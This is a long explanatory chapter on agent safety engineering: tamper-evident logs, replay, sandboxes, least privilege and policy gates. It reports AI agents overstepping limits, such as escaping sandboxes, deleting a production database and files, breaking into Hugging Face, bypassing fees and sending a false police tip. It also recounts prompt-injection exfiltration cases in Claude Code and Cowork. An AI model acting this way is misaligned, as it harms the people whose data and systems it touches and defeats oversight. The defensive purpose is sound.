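A gateway is a server that every tool call from a firm's agents goes through. AWS's guide *Secure agent tool usage* recommends that the gateway check each call against a written policy, outside the model's reasoning, and pass along the identities of both the agent and the original user. A firm with twenty agents then has one log in one format. If the firm has only one agent, the harness can do the same job.

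The gaps matter when an agent can run code. Suppose the agent writes a short script that sends an email by contacting the mail server directly. The harness records the script's text and the fact that it ran, but has no entry for the message. The gateway records nothing if the script bypasses it. The operating system can record the connection to the mail server, but not what was sent if the connection is encrypted. Only the mail provider has a record of the message.

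Even all five together may miss something, such as a copy of Ana's details that a remote server secretly sends out and its owner doesn't log. But for most of the firm's purposes, the harness's log and the provider's delivery log work well together, because they cover both ends of the call and neither company can edit the other's log.

### Logs that show alteration

Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence of a mistake. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

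*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. Here is a short chain with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer, so that nobody can find a different text with the same hash):

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create_account` returned "Account 4127 created" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | `send_message` to Ana returned "OK" | 7c1e | b94a |
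| 3 | Run finished | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose the message went to the wrong person, and somebody later changes the address in entry 2 to hide the mistake. The hash of the new text might be e3f0, which doesn't match the stored b94a. If that person also replaces the stored hash, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it depends on b94a. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain in the same way.

However, someone with control of the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onward and produce a consistent false chain. The firm therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash, 20d7, where that person can't change it, for instance with an outside auditor. The firm can also use the copy to detect whether entries have been cut off the end, since entries 1 and 2 alone would otherwise look like a complete log.

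A hash chain can't be used to detect an entry that the harness never wrote. If a bug had kept the message out of the log, "Run finished" would have followed entry 1, with 7c1e as its previous hash, and every check would have passed. The checks compare entries only with one another, so they would also pass if an entry were false when the harness wrote it.

To find omissions, the firm has to compare its log with somebody else's. If the mail provider delivered 1,003 welcome messages in a month and the harness logged 1,000 calls, the log could be missing three entries, or the provider could have delivered three messages twice.

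Tallam traces this kind of record-keeping to a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1970s work on computer security, which held that a system that can't prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. Tallam found that tamper detection worked as designed in tests of a reference implementation. Such tests show the chain is sound, but a firm still has to ensure every action reaches the log.

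### Replaying a run and running it again

If the firm reruns Ana's sign-up to investigate the duplicate, the model may make different choices, the database already contains her account, and she may get a third message. A replay avoids this by giving the agent recorded responses in place of live calls. People use the word "replay" for several different procedures, which depend on which parts are live:

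| Model | Tools | What it can test | Same result each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | The harness code between the calls | Yes, if the recording is complete |
| Live | Recorded | A new model or prompt | No, and it may request something that isn't in the recording |
| Recorded | Some live, with new code | A repaired tool | Only if the tool is repeatable |
| Live | Live | The whole system as it is now | No, and the actions happen again |

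*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping tamper-evident records of agent runs, has four replay modes (exact, mocked, semantic and forensic). It guarantees identical results only in the mocked mode, where stored text replaces the model's output. *PACE* also stores the model's output for replay. It reports any run with new model calls separately, as a non-deterministic replication.

With everything recorded, the replay of Ana's sign-up goes as follows:

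1. During the original run, a recorder between the harness and everything it calls saves each request and response in order.
2. For the replay, the firm starts the same harness code with the same sign-up notice.
3. The harness calls the model. The recorder returns the stored text, which requests `create_account`, without contacting the provider.
4. The harness requests the account. The recorder finds the matching request and returns "Account 4127 created", and the database doesn't change.
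5. The recorder answers the remaining calls in the same way, and no message goes out.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, states four conditions for replay to work. The replay must have the same starting point, code and settings as the original run. The harness must always do the same thing given the same data. The recording must include every outside response that affects the run, along with decisions about which part runs next. Before the recorder returns a stored response, it must check that the request matches the recorded one in content and position.

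The second and third conditions are easy to break by accident. For example, if the harness reads the computer's clock to put today's date in the model's input but doesn't record that reading, a replay on another day will differ from the original. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that fails in such a case and identifies the event responsible, and a permissive mode that allows the difference.

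*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what a run depends on into three classes: calculations, which can be rerun; data such as a customer table, which can be restored from a snapshot; and changing sources that nobody captured, which cannot be replayed. It adds that an accurate replay shows only that a run is consistent with its own recording. If the mail server returned "OK" and then lost the message, every replay will also return "OK", so replaying the run won't help detect the failure.

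### Calls that nobody recorded

A replay with a live model fails when the model makes a call that isn't in the recording. Suppose the firm wants to test a new model on Ana's recorded sign-up. The old model went straight to `create_account`, but the new one first calls `find_account` to check whether Ana is already a customer. Checking first is better behavior, but the recorder has no response to return for `find_account`.

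*Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough here, and that the tester has to decide on an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Each option has a drawback:

- Stopping the replay is safe, but it ends the test just where the new model differs from the old one.
- Returning the most similar stored response gives the model an answer to a different question.
- Making a live call brings in today's data, and if the call changes something, the action really happens.
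- Sending the call to a simulated tool lets the run continue, but the result is only as good as the simulation.

For the sign-up, a copy of the customer table from just before the run would be best, because Ana isn't in it yet. The live table would return the account the old model created.

Recordings are therefore much more useful for short runs. If a new model has a 5% chance at each step of making a call that isn't in the recording, independently of the other steps, only 36% (0.95²⁰) of its 20-step runs will contain no such call.

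The way a recorder looks up responses also affects whether a replay works. *The Log is the Agent* looks up a tool response by the tool's name and a hash of its inputs, and a model response by a hash of the entire request. Changing one word of the system prompt therefore makes every stored model response unusable. A key that doesn't include the call's position in the run can also cause errors if the agent makes the same call twice. For example, an agent might search the mail log and find nothing, then repeat the search and find the message, so two different responses would have the same key.

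### Turning an incident into a test

Developers often want to change one part of a failed run and keep the rest as it was. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recorder that lets developers choose which calls run live with new code and which get stored responses, an approach called cut-point replay.

In one test case, an agent had to sell about $1,000 worth of stock. The tool took the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The repaired tool limits the value of an order. To test the repair, Chronicle replays the model's original request from the recording and runs the tool's new code on it. If every response came from the recording, the tool's code would never run, so the test would give the same result for the faulty and repaired versions.

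Chawla and Koul created six such incidents, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a harmless rewording. A baseline that took every response from the recording failed all three versions each time.

They also introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the baseline caught none. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference to the tool's behavior on the recorded input, and 31 changed details that the test was designed not to check. None of the 141 let the original unsafe action through. But each test covers only one input, so it wouldn't catch an error that lets through a different oversized order.

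Recording added little overhead. Each call took an extra 23 microseconds and added at most 1.44 KB to the log. With a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within random variation. Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions and made no model calls.

These results show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how well it would handle real incidents. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, each run had only three steps, and scripted responses stood in for the model. Chronicle checks that the agent makes each kind of call the recorded number of times, but doesn't check their order. It can't record parallel tool calls, and it can't yet reproduce an exception, the signal many programs use to report an error such as a timeout. Ana's duplicate message started with a timeout, so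 the current version might not be able to replay it.

A different kind of system repeats successful runs to save money. *Good to Go* (2026) describes an engine for routine tasks that records an agent's tool calls once, substitutes variables for the details that change, and then repeats the calls each time without the model. The paper reports 99% success and 99% fewer tokens. This could suit the firm's sign-ups, where little changes except the customer's details. But the replayed calls have real effects, so they need the same idempotency keys and checks as the agent's own calls.

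### Records that nobody has read

Even a complete log doesn't help until somebody looks at it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that the company found its Claude models had taken:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
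- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In one of them, a model sent police a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was dated July 18 and that Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police had received the tip, but their system flagged it as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips. Both organizations therefore had evidence of the action for more than two months without acting on it.

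An automatic alarm might have shortened the delay if it had been set to go off whenever a test agent submitted a form to an outside website. AWS recommends alarms for refused calls and for sudden increases in invalid inputs, but neither would go off when an agent correctly fills in a form that it has permission to submit.

Recordings are hard to review partly because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

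Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed about 77 working years, so using a model was probably the only practical choice, though a model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking.

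In those tests, a configuration error gave Claude internet access that it was not supposed to have. An alarm on outgoing network connections could have revealed the error during the first affected test, without anyone searching transcripts for web addresses.

### Logs that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act doesn't specify a format or require a hash chain. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match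 and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short, because Anthropic learned of the January incident in August at the earliest. By then, a company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would no longer have had those from the incident.

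These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. The small firm's sign-up agent isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the firm to keep logs even after those dates. Data protection law already applies to any logs the firm does keep, and limits how long it may store Ana's details.

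### Volume, private data and secrets

At Chronicle's maximum of 1.44 KB per call, 1,000 sign-ups a month with five calls each would need only about 7 MB. Longer runs can take up far more, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *s* kilobytes and the log stores the full input each time, the total is

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2 KB, logging the full history at every step takes about 10 MB, compared with 200 KB if the log stores each new piece only once. But Greptime explains that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect.

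Privacy is a more serious problem than storage. A full log contains customers' addresses, the text of their messages and any password that passed through a tool, and often more employees can read the log than can read the original database. The leak in Cordon's main example began with an API key in an ordinary application log.

Chronicle removes secrets before writing to the log, which is safer than cleaning the log afterwards. But removing too much makes the log useless as evidence. If every email address becomes "[removed]", nobody can tell whether Ana's message went to Ana. The firm could replace each address with a consistent code, such as `customer-4127`, and keep the list linking codes to addresses in a separate file with stricter access. An ordinary hash of the address would not work well as the code, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash them all and look for a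 match.

If Ana asks the firm to erase her details from entry 2, removing them breaks the hash chain just as tampering would. The firm can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a separate key before they go into the log. Destroying Ana's key then makes her details unreadable everywhere in the log, but the encrypted text stays in place, so the hashes still match. The firm has to set this up before the first entry, because it can't encrypt old entries without rebuilding the chain.

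## Sandboxes: confining what a tool can reach

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It can prevent a tool from leaking a password, even if nobody learns that the tool tried, whereas a good log only lets a firm discover the leak afterwards.

Suppose the small firm's developer asks a coding agent to add a date picker to the sign-up form. The agent finds a package called `easy-date` and installs it. Like many packages, it includes a script that runs during installation. The script tries to read the file that holds the key to the firm's cloud account and send the key to a stranger's server. Nobody had vetted the package, which might have exposed the script.

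### A limit that needs no evidence

The agent's record of the installation says "added 1 package", just as it would for an honest package. A checker that receives only this record has to treat both packages alike. A sandbox avoids the problem by making the theft impossible. The theft takes two steps,

theft = read(key) ∧ send(key, stranger's server),

so blocking either one is enough, whatever the script prints.

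Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as people give agents more access. Confinement limits how much damage a failure can do.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why the company wants such a cap. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send a file of cloud keys to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case. With `easy-date`, the model has even less evidence of an attack, because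 it requests an ordinary installation and never reads the key itself.

### Six layers around one install script

File access rules are the simplest layer. The operating system blocks a command from opening certain files, and applies the same rules to every process the command starts, including the install script. Coding agents typically use Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If the rules deny access to the key file, the theft fails at the first step.

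A sandbox also needs to limit which files a tool can write to. A script with no network access could add a line to a file that the developer's terminal runs at startup, and that line would later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits to be effective.

A network list blocks the second step. The command has no direct connection to the internet. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of allowed ones. The firm has to include the package registry, or the installation fails. The stranger's server isn't on the list, so the script can read the key but can't send it there.

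The operating system has to enforce the limits on what a tool can reach. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes an early sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that pointed programs' proxy settings at a dead address. Most ordinary tools then failed to connect, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. OpenAI now runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, which the firewall can cut off from the network. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission, which the early version was designed to avoid.

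A container gives a program its own files and processes. The install script won't find the key there unless someone has copied it in or connected the folder that holds it. But a container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and hardware. If the script exploits a flaw in the kernel, it may get out of the container and reach the key.

gVisor adds a separate layer that does most of the kernel's work for the program in the container, so few of its requests reach the real kernel. An attack on a Linux flaw is then much less likely to work. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service, and each session's files are temporary.

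A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. If the install script takes over that kernel, it still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the key on the host. Firecracker runs small virtual machines with few simulated devices so that they start quickly.

In the last layer, the agent works on a throwaway copy of the project, on a machine that holds only dummy keys, so any key the script steals is worthless. The firm deletes the machine afterwards. Cordon's shadow copy of the files is similar, but its main purpose is rollback. A copy doesn't suit every job. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex has to work with the developer's real files and tools.

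| Layer | What it shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| File access rules | The kernel and every file the rules don't block | Little delay, but somebody has to list the sensitive files |
| Network list | The kernel and the files | Little delay, but each new address needs a decision, and some tools can't use the proxy |
| Container | The kernel and any connected folders | A short start-up, and moderate setup |
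| gVisor | The kernel, for far fewer requests, and any connected folders | As for a container, plus slower file and network operations |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and any connected folders | Starting a second operating system, and the most setup |
| Throwaway copy | Depends on where the copy runs | Time to copy the data and bring the results back |

Sandbox makers describe overhead and setup effort mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls the overhead of file and network rules "minimal", with some file operations slightly slower. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal or low for those rules, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize containers and virtual machines for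 using significant time and resources, and for also confining the effects that the user wanted.

Strong isolation can also make a tool less observable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine. Customers' security software couldn't inspect what happened inside. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but this doesn't provide live monitoring. The agent also couldn't respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

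### How Claude Code and Codex ship their sandboxes

The two products start from different defaults. This comparison comes from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen's account:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all, including key files | Nearly all |
| Files that commands can change | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The working folder, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
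| Network | No addresses allowed at first, with a prompt for each new one | Off |
| Git's stored history | Only its settings and automatic scripts are protected | Read-only |
| Windows, without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Suppose the firm's developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and uses it in manual mode, with sandboxed commands approved automatically. The installation of `easy-date` would go as follows:

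1. The agent runs the install command without asking.
2. The command needs the package registry. The developer gets a prompt and allows it.
3. The install script reads the key file, because the default rules permit it.
4. The script tries to contact the stranger's server, and the developer gets a second prompt.

The default protection therefore depends on the developer refusing the second prompt. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those were presumably for harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how many people would approve this one. But this prompt comes during an installation that the developer has just allowed to go online, and could easily look like part of it. The firm can avoid relying on the developer's answer by denying access to the key file, or by turning on a strict setting that blocks unlisted addresses without a prompt.

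With Codex, the installation fails because the network is off, and the agent asks for permission. If the developer lets the command run outside the sandbox, the install script runs outside too, with access to both the key and the internet. Keeping the command inside and allowing only the registry's address would be safer. Codex also supports file rules that make chosen paths unreadable.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs packages during a setup phase with network access, and then the agent works offline by default. Passwords and keys supplied by the user are available only during setup. This protects them from the agent, but not from a package like `easy-date` if the developer lists it for installation, because both the keys and the network are available during setup.

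Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the same computer run with the user's full access. If the firm had installed `postmark-mcp` locally, this sandbox wouldn't have stopped the extra copies of its emails. Anthropic recommends confining such a server by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

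Both companies present sandboxes partly as a way to interrupt people less. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a second model reviewed them and approved 713. Of the seven it rejected, only three led to a question to the user. In general, sessions with this reviewer stopped for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, a reduction that comes from the reviewer as well as the sandbox.

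These figures measure interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it broke. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to an allowed address because they ignore the proxy. Several common command-line tools may also fail on macOS.

Users can get around these problems by weakening the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude Code may offer to run the command again outside. A rule that already approves the command also approves this second attempt, so the developer may get no prompt. If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Organizations can turn off both behaviors.

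Codex has an option that removes the sandbox and all approvals, which OpenAI advises against. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so this rule removes most of the protection. OpenAI says its own, stricter policy for using Codex requires the sandbox, allows expected addresses and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

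### The report of 48,000 deleted files

A sandbox may also have to protect files from an agent's mistakes. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) treated this as an allegation, and the post has since been deleted. The other accounts rely on the same post, so the explanation of what went wrong is also an allegation.

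InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which retells Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), gives the most detail. The developer had reportedly told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folder links, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent allegedly followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the error to a cleanup script the agent wrote, which didn't recognize the links. The deletion reportedly also destroyed the Git history needed to restore the files.

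If this account is right, a rule that let the agent change only the project folder might not have helped, because the live files may have been in that folder too. The rule needed to allow deletions only in the test copy, and to apply to each file's real location. Suppose the agent deletes `test\data\prices.csv`, where `data` is a link to the live folder. Checking the path as written would allow the deletion because the path starts with `test`, while following the link first would show that the file is in the live folder, so the deletion would be blocked. Anthropic gives the same advice about links when describing Claude Cowork's file limits.

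Read-only access to the live files would probably have been the best boundary, because the tests could still have read the data through the links. Claude Cowork has a mode that lets an agent read and change files but not delete them. That mode would have prevented the deletion, though an agent could still empty a file by overwriting it.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so it would not have helped if the developer was running Claude Code that way. Codex's Windows sandbox allows changes only in particular folders, and the operating system checks the real folder that a link leads to, so it would probably have blocked a deletion through a link to somewhere outside the working folder. It also makes Git's history read-only, but it would not have protected live files inside the working folder.

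A container or virtual machine holding only the test copy would have protected the live files in either case, because the files the links pointed to wouldn't have existed inside it. The tests would therefore have needed real copies of the data. Reddit users suggested keeping a copy of the project on a remote service such as GitHub, which wouldn't have prevented the deletion but would have made recovery much easier.

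### Data that leaves by a permitted route

In the `easy-date` case, the script failed because the stranger's server wasn't on the list. But data can also leave through an allowed address. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how this could happen in Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A harmful file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy let the files through because the address was on the list.

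Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything that anyone can do there. Its new proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the current session's credential, so an upload to someone else's account fails. This fix is harder to apply to other companies' addresses. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't read encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com can let data leak out.

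Two actions that are each permitted can together cause a leak. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to start a new project with a settings file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes with the project. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5. A sandbox that blocked GitHub would have prevented the leak, but also stopped the user from publishing anything there, and the researchers expect users to switch such limits off quickly.

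The proposed alternative is a small sandbox around each risky operation inside a tool, with limits that can change from call to call. A program first analyzes the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. The tool's developer then wraps each of these operations in a sandbox. The harness might restrict writing to the project folder for one call and block network access for the next. The analysis also checks for operations the developer left unwrapped, and in a trial on one real MCP server, it found unprotected effects. The method needs the developer's cooperation, and for a remote server it also needs proof that the server is running the code that was analyzed.

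A local sandbox cannot control what a remote service, such as an outside `create_account` server, does with data it has received. The same applies to a model that runs on another company's computers, so the firm using it can only limit what it sends. Anthropic points out that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

Shared services can also connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. Suppose the firm runs its sign-up agent and its coding agent in two virtual machines that can't reach each other directly, but both agents can write to the same database. If the coding agent copies a harmful instruction into a customer's record, the sign-up agent may read it there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises using separate environments for workloads that must not share data, but this only works if the services they use are separate too.

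### Testing the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. The August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, is strong evidence that isolation must be tested.

An agent may test a sandbox's boundary even without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. In its experience, established components such as gVisor and hypervisors have held up, while parts it built itself, such as the proxy in the Cowork case, have failed. This is one company's account of its own products, but it is a reason for firms to prefer widely used components and focus their tests on the parts they add.

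Tests also need to cover when the boundary takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before a Claude Code user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code loaded the project's settings at startup. Those settings could contain a command, which ran before the trust prompt appeared. Claude Code now loads the settings only after the user answers the prompt.

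The firm could test its sandbox with a harmless script that imitates `easy-date`. The script would try to read a file containing a dummy key, change a file outside the project and contact an unlisted address that the firm controls. All three attempts should fail, and the firm should repeat the test after every update or settings change. The agent has to run the script itself, because commands that a developer types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

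## Permissions and human approval

A sandbox can limit which addresses an agent contacts, but an agent with a powerful key can still do great damage at a permitted address. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent used such a key to delete a company's live database in nine seconds. The database belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses.

### The PocketOS deletion

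According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test copy of the system, it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's databases. This required a token, a key that a program uses to identify itself, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request with `curl`, a command-line program, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data.

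The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, describes the same request but adds that Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps separate disaster copies offsite.

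Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and says PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists restrict where they work but not which operations they allow, so Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have made an ordinary token just for domains.

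Several measures could have interrupted the chain:

| Step | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent found the token | Keeping the token out of any file the agent could read |
| It used a domain token to delete a volume | A token limited to domains, or probably one limited to the test environment |
| It sent the request straight to Railway | A network list without Railway's address, or a gate that refuses deletions |
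| Railway deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had |
| The backups went too | Backups in a separate account that the token couldn't reach |

The agent had written rules against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but they didn't stop it. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". He also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The model wrote this afterwards in answer to his question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

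Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted earlier, on April 13, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were permanent and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. The principle is decades older than AI agents, but people often break it by giving an agent their own login, which lets the agent do everything they can do.

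The small firm could instead give each agent a separate identity. The sign-up agent's login would let it create accounts and send messages but not delete anything. The firm could then cancel one agent's access without locking out other users, and its logs would show which agent made each call.

**Credentials** should also be narrow and short-lived. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after it was created, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. It is even safer if the agent never holds the credential and the software that forwards its calls adds it instead. Railway's newer MCP server comes close to this. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the short-lived tokens are never stored in a file. But an agent that also has a shell and an old token can bypass the server, as the one at PocketOS could have, so Abdelwahab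 overstates the protection when he writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there because the server offers only a fixed set of tools.

Read-only access is a sensible default, although an agent can still leak what it reads. An agent investigating slow sign-ups can start with a database login that can't change anything, and a person can grant more access if the repair requires it. The database enforces this limit, whereas MCP's "read-only" label is only the server's description of its own tool.

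**Spending and rate limits** cap the total harm from calls that are each permitted. If a firm allows refunds of up to $500 and at most 20 a day, a faulty agent can lose up to $10,000 a day. AWS warns against treating rate limits as only a way to save money, because an agent stuck in a loop can affect other systems long before a person responds.

Agents that can start other agents need a limit on the total number. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models this as a branching process. If each agent asks to start *b* others and a reviewer approves a share *a* of the requests, each agent starts *ab* others on average. The chain dies out if *a* is below 1/*b*. With *b* = 3 and 90% approval, *ab* is 2.7, and the tenth generation would contain about 20,000 agents on average. Refusing one request in ten does little to limit this growth, but a total limit of 50 agents stops it.

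### A refund rule outside the model

A gateway can also act as a policy gate, comparing each tool call with written rules before forwarding it. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, gives an example for a refund tool, which in simplified form is

permit `process_refund` when caller = "refund-agent" and amount < 500.

Suppose Ana Ruiz has paid $40 twice by mistake, and the firm's refund agent handles her complaint:

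1. The model produces a call to `process_refund` with Ana's order number and the amount, 40.
2. The harness sends the call to the gate with a login that identifies the agent. The model doesn't write this login, so it can't pretend to be somebody else.
3. The gate confirms the caller, finds that 40 is less than 500, and forwards the call.
4. The payment service refunds $40, and the agent gets the result.

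Now suppose another customer's email persuades the model to refund $4,000. The agent makes the call in the same way, but the gate returns a refusal because 4,000 isn't less than 500, and the payment service never receives the request. The email isn't an input to the gate, so a more persuasive one wouldn't change the result.

The agent could still make eight $499 refunds, totaling $3,992. Brooker describes a better rule, which allows one refund per order, of no more than the purchase price. To apply it, the gate needs the price from the firm's own records, because the model could get the price wrong too. The gate also has to record each refund before forwarding it, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. It should also recognize a retry with the same idempotency key, or the rule would block a legitimate second attempt after a timeout.

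Brooker uses this kind of gate to argue for a "box", a strict and deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. He argues that people use agents for their flexibility, and that limits inside the model reduce that flexibility without giving a firm guarantee. With a box, the company can calculate the largest possible refund without considering every trick that might fool the model. The agent's computer must be able to send network traffic only to the gate, or the agent could bypass it.

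Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) who works on safety and policy for agents, builds his example from AWS products, though he says his opinions are his own. His argument doesn't depend on those products, and the PocketOS case supports it, since the rules in the agent's prompt didn't stop it and a gate would have. But a box enforces only the rules that somebody has written, so it will allow a $40 refund to a customer who isn't owed one. AWS also offers to turn plain-language instructions into formal rules, and a person should check the result, because the gate will enforce any mistakes in them.

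A rule can list what the gate refuses or what it permits. AWS recommends the second approach, called default deny, in which the gate refuses any call that no rule allows. If the firm forgets to list a harmless tool, somebody has to add a rule before agents can use it, whereas a dangerous tool missing from a list of refusals might go unnoticed until an agent used it.

### Why removing tools by name can fail

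Suppose the firm decides that its coding agent shouldn't delete storage and removes the tool `delete_volume`. The agent can still use its shell to run `curl` and send the same request. What matters is a tool's reach, meaning everything it can bring about, directly or through other tools and programs. If *D*(*t*) is the set of effects that tool *t* has directly, and it can start *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, then

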